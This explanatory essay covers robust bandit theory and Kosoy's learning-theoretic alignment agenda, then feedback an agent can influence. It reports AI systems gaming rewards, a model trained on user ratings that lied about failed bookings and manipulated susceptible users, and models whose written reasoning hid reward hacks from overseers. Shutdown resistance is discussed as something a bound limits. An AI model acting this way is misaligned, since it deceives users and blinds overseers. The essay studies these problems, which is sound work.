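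A very capable assistant might predict its user well and still share the world with other assistants as capable as itself. Even without those other assistants, an exact model of the physical world would need far more computation than any agent inside it has, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. In their example, fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of a household robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but the people around it may react to what it did last week in ways it cannot foresee.

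### Hypotheses that leave something open

One approach is to accept a loss proportional to the model's error. If the best available model is wrong by 0.01 per round, the accepted loss over a million rounds is 10,000. Appel and Kosoy object that such results usually require the model to be about equally accurate everywhere, while real approximations tend to fail in particular places.

Another approach makes no assumptions about how rewards are generated and compares the learner with the best single arm in hindsight. Exp3, a standard method of this kind, has regret of about √(KT) for K arms and T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 3,200. With a million arms and the same number of rounds, it is about a million, which is the maximum total reward if each round's reward is at most 1.

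*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) keeps the hypotheses but lets each one describe only part of the world. Appel and Kosoy later renamed these problems "robust bandits". A hypothesis h gives, for each arm x, a set h(x) of possible probability distributions over outcomes. At the start, an adversary picks the true hypothesis h\*, which the learner does not know. In each round, the learner picks an arm x, the adversary picks any distribution in h\*(x), and the learner sees an outcome y drawn from it. The adversary's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The adversary mostly stands for whatever the learner cannot model, and need not represent an enemy.

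The value that arm x guarantees under hypothesis h is its average reward in the worst case,

$$G_h(x) = \min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_{P}[r(x,y)],$$

where y is an outcome from the distribution P. Regret compares the learner with the best guarantee under the true hypothesis:

$$R_T = T \max_x G_{h^*}(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\right].$$

Suppose arm A has a mean reward of 0.5, and the true hypothesis specifies only that arm B's mean in any round lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Arm A offers the best guarantee, so the benchmark is 0.5 regardless of B's actual rewards.

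| What arm B pays on average | Regret per round of always playing A | Regret per round of always playing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in every round | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 in turn | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 in every round | 0 | −0.3 |

In the last row, a learner that always plays A misses out on 300,000 in reward over a million rounds and still has no regret. This is the drawback of a benchmark that stays meaningful when B is unpredictable.

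The learner has to do better if it also considers sharper hypotheses. Suppose another hypothesis puts B's mean between 0.7 and 0.9. If B's reward is 0.8 in every round, both hypotheses are true, and low regret under the sharper one requires an average reward of about 0.7 per round. Always playing A falls short of that by 0.2 per round. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis must match the best guarantee that any true hypothesis provides.

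People sometimes judge bets by their worst case too. In a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People usually value a bet on either colour that pays $100 less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the two bets on the second urn would be worth $100 in total, so they couldn't both be worth less than $50, the value of each bet on the first urn. If someone allows for any share of red from 40 to 60 per cent and considers the worst case, each bet on the second urn is worth $40.

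### What the learner has to learn

With only two arms, Exp3 already has low regret, because the best arm in hindsight earns at least what A guarantees. The theory of robust bandits becomes useful when there are too many arms to try and the hypotheses connect them.

In Kosoy's example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. People in one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The total number of trips is steady on average, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. Suppose 800 people drive from the neighbourhood and 200 use the third road. Every light has a 60-second cycle in which each direction is red for 10 to 50 seconds.

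| Red light on the beach road | Red light on the cinema road | Average wait if all 800 go to the beach | Average wait if all 800 go to the cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 50 seconds | 5 seconds | 21 seconds |

The first setting has the best guarantee. The learner can find it using only the two totals, 800 and 200, without predicting where people will go.

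The totals are averages that the hypothesis fixes exactly, and Kosoy's main theorem covers hypotheses that consist of linear equations, as this one does. A range such as 0.3 to 0.9 is an inequality, and Kosoy warns that hypotheses with inequalities often lead to poor bounds when the number of arms is unlimited. In one family of problems with $D$ dimensions, as the hypotheses approach inequalities, regret grows at least like $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, which is $T^{0.9}$ for $D = 21$.

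For the linear equations, regret is of order √T times several factors, including the square of the number of unknown parameters. Appel and Kosoy replace that square with the number itself, so with 100 unknowns the factor falls from 10,000 to 100. They also extend the theory to problems in which actions change the situation, provided the agent restarts after a fixed number of steps.

Appel and Kosoy's forecasting method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market's odds are the agent's forecast. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor makes money whenever the forecast strays far from what the hypothesis allows. The total amount of money is fixed, so the forecast cannot stray for long. Another bettor profits when the forecast overestimates the rewards. The agent then randomizes its actions to limit its loss under any hypothesis that its next observations would not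 help rule out. This resembles the balance between regret and information in information-directed sampling. Appel and Kosoy do not show how to run the algorithm in a reasonable time.

### A learner that runs in reasonable time

Kosoy and Pathak give the first efficient method for a class of robust linear bandits in which the possible arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball in some number of dimensions. The reward is a known linear function of the arm and the outcome, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome.

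Their simpler learner divides the game into blocks of n rounds and plays one arm throughout each block, so that the average outcome is accurate to about 1/√n. It keeps a region of arm–outcome combinations that past results suggest are possible. If an arm has no outcome in the region, the learner tries that arm. Otherwise, it plays the arm whose worst reward within the region is highest. These worst rewards are optimistic estimates, because the adversary may have worse outcomes available that the learner has not yet seen.

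If the average from a block falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Each enlargement multiplies the region's volume by at least a fixed factor, so only about log n of them can occur. A block that leads to an enlargement may lose up to n, and any other block loses about √n. The total is about

$$n\log n + \frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

which is of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms, when n is $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, the learner plays 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds. It may never discover some of the outcomes the adversary could have chosen, but if the adversary never uses them they do no harm.

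The better learner checks the running average after every round, instead of waiting for a block to end, and switches as soon as the results depart clearly enough from what it already knows. It then loses about √T in each block, plus about 1/√T for every round the block lasts, and there are about log T blocks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, total regret is of order √T, or about 1,000 instead of 10,000 for a million rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. No method can make regret grow more slowly than √T, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that rate is already the limit.

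Small changes to the class make the problem NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak prove this for three changes:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball.
- The arms form a shape with flat faces, described by a list of inequalities.
- The equations multiply the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters together.

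In each case, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. They also construct a problem in which this is easy but learning is still hard.

The simplex is the most worrying case because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Kosoy's medical example needs one, since a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines each month and the outcome is some combination of three symptoms, one of which nobody can predict well. The efficient method does not cover such problems in general, though special cases may still be tractable.

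### The reward is still known

The learner in a robust bandit sees the outcome and calculates its reward from a function it was given. In the painkiller example, it would know from the start that an alert day is worth 0.7 to the patient. The sets of distributions represent uncertainty about φ, what each action causes, but the model includes no uncertainty about θ, what the patient wants.

Adding that doubt could leave the agent with no guarantee of learning anything. Suppose an agent has to learn θ from a person's answers to yes-or-no questions, and its hypothesis is only that the person answers correctly between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the answers are coin tosses and provide no information. To guarantee that it will learn something, the agent needs a more specific model of the person, which is more likely to be false.

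### From a regret bound to aligned behaviour

Robust bandits belong to a larger programme that Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda. It starts from properties that an AI system ought to have and then looks for algorithms that provably have them. Kosoy argues that if the objective reflects what people want, a proof that an algorithm performs well is also, to some extent, a proof that it is aligned. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

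1. There is an objective on which an agent can score well only by treating people as they would want, which includes accepting correction.
2. A specified algorithm has a proven limit on its regret for that objective.
3. At least one of the algorithm's hypotheses is true of the real world.
4. The limit is small compared with the loss from anything that people need to rule out.
5. The system that people run is that algorithm, and it affects the world only through the outputs that the proof covers.

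Suppose that disabling an off switch would lose 10,000 on the objective, and that the agent's expected regret is at most 100. The agent can then disable the switch with a probability of at most 1 per cent, because a higher probability would push its expected regret above 100. This limit needs no special treatment of off switches in the proof.

One of Kosoy's proposed standards, the Hippocratic principle, could be the first item on the list. It says that an agent helping with a project should not make the project more likely to fail than it would be without help. In her design, the agent and the user share a keyboard, and the user regularly reports the chances of success and failure. The agent learns what the user tends to do, and might then draw five samples of how the user could spend the next hour and carry out the one it expects to leave the user most optimistic. If the user has a 1 per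 cent chance of ruining the project in that hour, the agent has at most a 5 per cent chance, because it can ruin the project only if one of the five samples would. It takes over only when the expected improvement outweighs the extra risk. The design relies on the user forecasting failure accurately.

Robust bandits make the third premise easier to satisfy, since a hypothesis can be true without being complete. But they also weaken the inference from low regret to good behaviour. In an ordinary bandit problem, no action can beat the benchmark on average, so the agent cannot offset the loss from a harmful one. In a robust bandit, an agent that earns 0.8 per round against a guarantee of 0.5 builds up a surplus of 300,000 over a million rounds. It could then do 10,000 worth of damage 30 times and still have no regret, unless one of its other hypotheses is also true and guarantees more. A safety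 argument would have to include the harm in the guarantee or limit it separately.

The fourth premise is also demanding, because even a low regret bound can allow a catastrophe. Kosoy's delegative learning adds a mentor for that reason.

### Whether the trained system pursues the objective

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes Physicalist Superimitation, a proposed method for learning a user's values and acting on them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed a draft of the overview, has questioned relying so heavily on a regret bound. His doubts mainly concern the fifth premise.

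A bound holds for a specified algorithm, but developers usually produce capable systems by training, and a trained system may pursue something other than the score used to train it. Byrnes compares this with evolution, which selected human brains for reproduction and produced people who use contraceptives. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, likewise warns that a model can do well on its training objective and act unsafely in another setting.

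Low regret in training doesn't rule out a change in behaviour after release. Suppose one system chooses the action that most helps its users, another chooses the action that will get the highest rating, and in a million training rounds these are always the same action. Both systems have zero regret. If the second is later used where nobody rates it, its behaviour may be completely different. A theorem that covered the rounds after release would rule out such a change, but it would have to apply to the trained system itself, in the situations it encounters then.

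Byrnes accepts that the simple Bayesian algorithms in many of these proofs, which assign probabilities to a list of hypotheses and update them on evidence, have little room for goals of their own. But he doubts that such an algorithm could become capable enough. To predict what a researcher will write next, a system may first need to come up with the researcher's new idea itself. Byrnes expects this to require a system that tries out lines of thought and is rewarded for the useful ones. Such a system might learn that staying switched on helps it understand more. He concludes that proving a regret bound for it, if one exists at all, would require dealing with that tendency explicitly, and so would still involve solving the hard part of alignment.

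Kosoy replies that the average regret of any learning algorithm worth using must go to zero relative to some natural prior. She thinks this is true of deep learning too, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or the rate. If she is right, the theory may eventually apply to the systems people build. But until somebody can describe the prior, developers can't tell whether such a bound covers the situations a system will meet after release. Byrnes's claim that capable systems must direct their own thinking is also a conjecture. But the argument does not yet apply to today's language models, because they are products of training and no one has proved a bound of the required kind for them.

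The fifth premise also excludes side effects of the computation itself, such as a program exploiting a hardware fault to send messages. Kosoy's main suggestion is homomorphic encryption, which runs a program on data that stay encrypted throughout, though this would be extremely slow.

### Capable enough to do harm

Kosoy points out that her own approach's regret bound guarantees nothing if a user's beliefs are too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe accurately. Partial hypotheses may capture some of those beliefs, but perhaps too few. An agent could then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not capable enough to know that it shouldn't. Greater capability might fix this, so the danger is greatest for systems of intermediate capability.

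She proposes a second condition to hold alongside the regret bound, which limits what she calls dangerousness. Let S be some event that the agent can observe, such as the arrival of a better AI system. One policy follows a fairly safe baseline until S, and the other follows the agent. After S, both switch to whatever is best by the user's own lights. The agent's dangerousness is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\text{baseline until } S)] - \mathbb{E}[U(\text{agent until } S)],$$

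where U is the total value to the user, including everything after S. If this is zero or less, running the agent leaves the user no worse off.

Suppose the baseline yields 1 a year for ten years, and then a better system yields 10 a year for another 90, for a total of 910. The agent yields 2 a year for the first ten years but uses up something the better system needs, so the next 90 years also yield only 2 a year. Its total is 200 and its dangerousness is 710. If we compared the two after only ten years, the agent would be ahead by 10.

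A limit on dangerousness also restricts how an agent can resist shutdown. An agent would have high dangerousness if it did lasting harm to the person trying to switch it off, or if it resisted for a long time while the user lost value. So as long as the user really thinks shutdown is best, the limit allows at most brief, harmless resistance.

This also gives Kosoy a partial answer to Byrnes. A system built from poorly understood parts could attach a formal certificate to each action that the action is safe enough, which a simple program could check. Nobody would then have to trust the part that proposed the action, although that part could still do harm through side effects of its computation.

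Kosoy thinks an agent could meet the condition without an accurate prior over the user's beliefs. It can ask the user questions at random and test whether it predicts the answers. If it predicts 300 in a row correctly, it can be 95 per cent confident that it would be wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of questions drawn in the same way. It would then depart from the baseline only when it can use this tested knowledge to show that an action is safe. If the user's answers depend on the order of the questions, so that several interpretations fit equally well, she thinks any of them should be good enough.

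She also gives a reason this might fail. The user may need to hear arguments for and against an action before judging it. The agent can test how the user answers a question, but it can't test every rebuttal that might change the user's mind, so it could never be certain that an approval would last.

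## Feedback that the agent can influence

In a bandit problem, choosing an arm doesn't change the arms. Most of the alignment models make the same assumption about the person. The agent's actions may reveal more or less about the preference parameter θ, but they never change θ or how the person reports it. A real assistant can change both the person's preferences and how they report them, because it talks to the people who judge it.

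### One extra action

Suppose an assistant sends a reader one of two news digests each day. The calm digest is worth 0.8 a day to the reader and the outraged one 0.3. The assistant never sees these values, but it can ask, at no cost, whether a digest was worth reading. The reader says yes 80 per cent of the time for the calm digest and 30 per cent for the outraged one, so a few dozen answers are enough to identify the better digest.

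If we add a third action, the assistant can spend a day sending alarming messages, which are worth nothing to the reader. Afterwards, the reader says yes to the outraged digest 95 per cent of the time.

| Plan for 1,000 days | Score by the reader's answers | Score by the original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Calm digest every day | 800 | 800 |
| Alarming messages on day 1, then the outraged digest | 949 | 300 |

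An agent that maximises favourable answers gains 149 from the second plan, while the reader loses 500 by the standard they started with.

This can happen even if the agent doesn't plan it. Suppose the agent assumes that θ is fixed and has 100 answers about the outraged digest, 30 of them favourable. It then tries the alarming messages once, as an experiment. As it keeps asking, the overall share of favourable answers rises, passing 80 per cent after about 330 more answers. The agent switches to the outraged digest, and further questions only make it more confident.

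The agent could receive the same new answers for two different reasons. The reader may still get only 0.3 from the outraged digest but be too anxious to judge it properly, in which case the report is false and the preference hasn't changed. Or the reader may really have come to enjoy outrage.

### When the report is false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study the first case. Each state s has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, but the agent observes

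$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can differ between states. Regret counts only true reward. One of their examples is a real agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets for points, while losing every race. Another is an imaginary house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

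If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can have less than half the worst-case regret of the worst agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which a true reward of x becomes 1 − x and a different corruption function makes the observations identical. The agent must behave the same in both, so an agent that earns a true reward of 900 over 1,000 rounds in one world earns 100 in the other. The robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes.

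Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even so, they construct problems with at most two corrupt states where Bayesian agents do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the worst-case loss approaches 0.99 per round, even for an agent that aims only at true reward and treats its observations as evidence. Once the agent has visited every state, it settles on the one that seems best, and in some world that fits its observations, that state is corrupt. Worst cases matter here because an agent that searches for high observed reward tends to find the states where an error inflates that reward.

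The difficulty arises partly because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other report to compare with an inflated one. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which tells an agent in one state about the value of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be in the shower. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can trust the majority of reports from more than 2q states, or a single report from a state known to be safe. With two corrupt rooms, reports from five rooms are enough, since at least three are true. If the agent can learn the value of every state in one of these ways, its average regret goes to zero.

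In the bandit alignment problem, the agent can already ask about an arm without playing it. This protects the agent when playing an arm distorts only the report on that arm. But the anxious reader gives distorted answers every day after the alarming messages, whatever the assistant is doing, so asking on 500 days produces the same false majority as asking on five.

Researchers have disagreed about whether assistance games avoid the problem. The agent in such a game is trying to satisfy the true θ, so it gains nothing by falsifying the evidence. Everitt and colleagues answer with an example in which a robot may be misreading a person's actions in one state. The person may like that state, or may dislike it and be misread, and both hypotheses predict the same observations. If the person dislikes the state but the robot considers a misreading less likely, the robot stays there permanently and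 has the maximum possible regret. To avoid this, it would need evidence that the error does not affect.

Without such evidence, Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising less. A "quantilising" agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. Suppose 10 of 10,000 states are corrupt, and at least 316 have a true reward of 0.968 or more. An agent that picks among the states with an observed reward of at least 0.968 has about a 3 per cent chance of choosing a corrupt one, and its regret is at most about 0.06 per round. If a quarter of all states are corrupt, the best bound of this kind on regret is 0.75 per round.

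### When the preference itself changes

If the reader has come to enjoy outrage, a perfectly accurate report doesn't solve the problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, in which θ changes along with the state s:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

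Each θ includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as beliefs and moods. Each also has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same step can be good according to one θ and bad according to another. Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob values seeing them at −100, and he does not want to be shown them even if he would later come to believe them. Once he believes them, he values seeing them at +100. If each step is scored by his preferences at that time, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to keep showing them.

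The mathematics alone does not show that this outcome is bad. The same numbers would apply if the system gave violin lessons to a child who hated them at first and later loved them, which would be good teaching.

Carroll and colleagues say that an agent influences someone if θ develops differently than it would have if the agent had done nothing. They then compare eight objectives the agent could have.

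| Objective | Preferences that determine the score | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each step | Rewards the agent for creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Gives earlier objections no weight, so it rewards influence even more |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Prevents the person from changing their mind |
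| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the agent | Gives no credit for helping people to improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, but the agent must not change how they develop | May rule out almost any action |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Makes the agent less useful and still allows some influence |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to choose it |
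| Unambiguous improvement | All of them, and each must rate the agent at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The initial objective can still give an agent a reason to influence people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that maximises his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though each step is worth −10 by the preferences he has by then.

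Carroll and colleagues proposed the last objective themselves. It would protect Bob because, by his original preferences, any exposure to conspiracy theories is worse than nothing. It would also stop the violin lessons for the same reason.

Changing the horizon does not remove all the incentives either. An assistant that planned less than a week ahead would not send the alarming messages, because it takes a week of better answers to make up for the lost day. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple problems with two possible preferences, if influence raises the best achievable long-run average at all, it becomes optimal under the real-time objective once the horizon is long enough. But a short horizon encourages clickbait, which attracts clicks today and reduces trust later. An agent with a longer horizon may not use it.

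Bandit theorists have methods for preferences that change in response to the agent, though such preferences can make low regret impossible, as in the assistance game with an adversary. *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits* (Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares the agent with the best fixed sequence of arms, because the best single arm is no longer a sensible benchmark when earlier content changes what people enjoy. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023) achieves sublinear regret for some kinds of users whose past choices shape their later ones. In *Influencing Bandits* (2024), the goal is to change people's preferences, so an agent that left them alone would have regret. These methods can handle a changing θ, but the designer still decides whose preferences count.

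### Training on users' ratings

Carroll and colleagues say standard RLHF resembles the final objective, because raters judge a response after reading it. A response that wins them over by flattery or by hiding a problem can therefore score well.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far a model could influence its feedback, using simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, on the ratings of its latest conversations. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

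Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use when users wanted support for it, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the dangers of things users were considering. When its booking tool failed and users couldn't see the failure, it told them the booking had succeeded.

In that first experiment, every user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible and gave them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of missing the susceptible users. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

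Adding ordinary safety data to the training, even as 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

The experiment shows the effect of training on such ratings, but not how many people would give them. The users were language models instructed to reward harmful behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater and can use only weaknesses that many people share. An assistant that remembers its users could also use weaknesses specific to each of them. *From Preference Data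 to Personalization* (2026) cites work reporting that interaction context often makes models more sycophantic, and that training them to be warm can have the same effect.

### How agreement spreads

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes two stages. First, raters who favour agreement over correctness can produce a reward model with the same bias. Training then amplifies agreement if agreeable responses are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards.

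Training can make a model agree with users' false statements more often, even if agreement scores lower than correction on average. Suppose a user states something false. The starting model corrects the user 70 per cent of the time, agrees curtly 20 per cent of the time and agrees warmly 10 per cent of the time. The reward model scores these responses 1, 0 and 2, so the average is 1 for correction and 0.67 for agreement. With the usual penalty λ for moving away from the starting model, the trained model agrees 33 per cent of the time when λ is 1, 52 per cent when it is 0.5 and 89 per cent when it is 0.25.

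*Epistemic Traps* (2026) attributes sycophancy to a misspecified model of people. In its analysis, the agent represents preferences on a single scale and cannot separate honesty from agreement. If the feedback usually favours agreement, the agent rationally concludes that people want agreement. More of the same feedback won't correct this conclusion, because the agent's hypotheses don't include the true explanation.

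*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that sycophancy increases significantly during RLHF. It also reports that changes to the prompt or to a model's internal activations can raise or lower sycophancy, so developers can reduce it without new ratings. They still need some other way to decide how much a model should agree with users.

### What overseers get to see

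Developers also read the reasoning that models write before they answer, partly to catch reward hacks, which are solutions that earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Training that penalises the content of this reasoning can change the written reasoning without changing the model's behaviour.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes such a case. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also acted on the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by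 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the difference, although the evidence is only one pair of runs.

Leaving the reasoning out of the penalty may not be enough to keep it honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that openly available models learned to hack coding tasks in experiments. When training penalized them for moving away from the original model, they still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem, possibly because honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

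### Possible repairs

One repair is to judge the agent by a fixed reference preference. For example, the assistant could use only the answers the reader gave before the alarming messages. This would stop it from switching to the outraged digest, but 100 old answers leave a typical error of about 5 percentage points that nobody can reduce, and they contain no information about a digest that didn't exist then. People also have good reasons to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction. If her first request were the fixed reference, the assistant would have to keep refusing.

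Developers could instead gather feedback from people the agent hasn't influenced. Someone who never saw the alarming messages could judge whether the outraged digest was good for the reader. But an outside judge may know little about the reader's tastes and can still miss subtle influence. The language model that filtered the booking conversations was such a judge, and it let through the attempts to discourage people from travelling.

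A third option is to limit influence directly. This requires estimating how the person's preferences would have developed without the agent, which is difficult when someone has used an assistant every day for years. A strict limit would also rule out much of the value of a tutor or a therapist. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, which leaves designers to decide which kinds are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about this, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whether a person's earlier or later preferences count.

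Greater capability makes all three repairs harder. An agent that can plan over months can influence people in ways that a system trained on single replies could never discover. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to produce more effective manipulation. Their own tests with conversations of up to ten steps didn't show this, apparently because training was unstable. A more capable agent also does more that its users can't check, like the failed booking. And if most people use the same assistant, there are few people whose judgement it hasn't affected.

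A more capable agent might also be better at recognising when it has distorted someone's answers. Greater capability would help if the agent had some evidence that the distortion hadn't affected, but no agent can use intelligence alone to distinguish two explanations that predict the same observations. Capability would help even less if the agent had changed the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent already knows every preference the person could have and how each action would change it, and their eight objectives still give different answers about what the agent should do.
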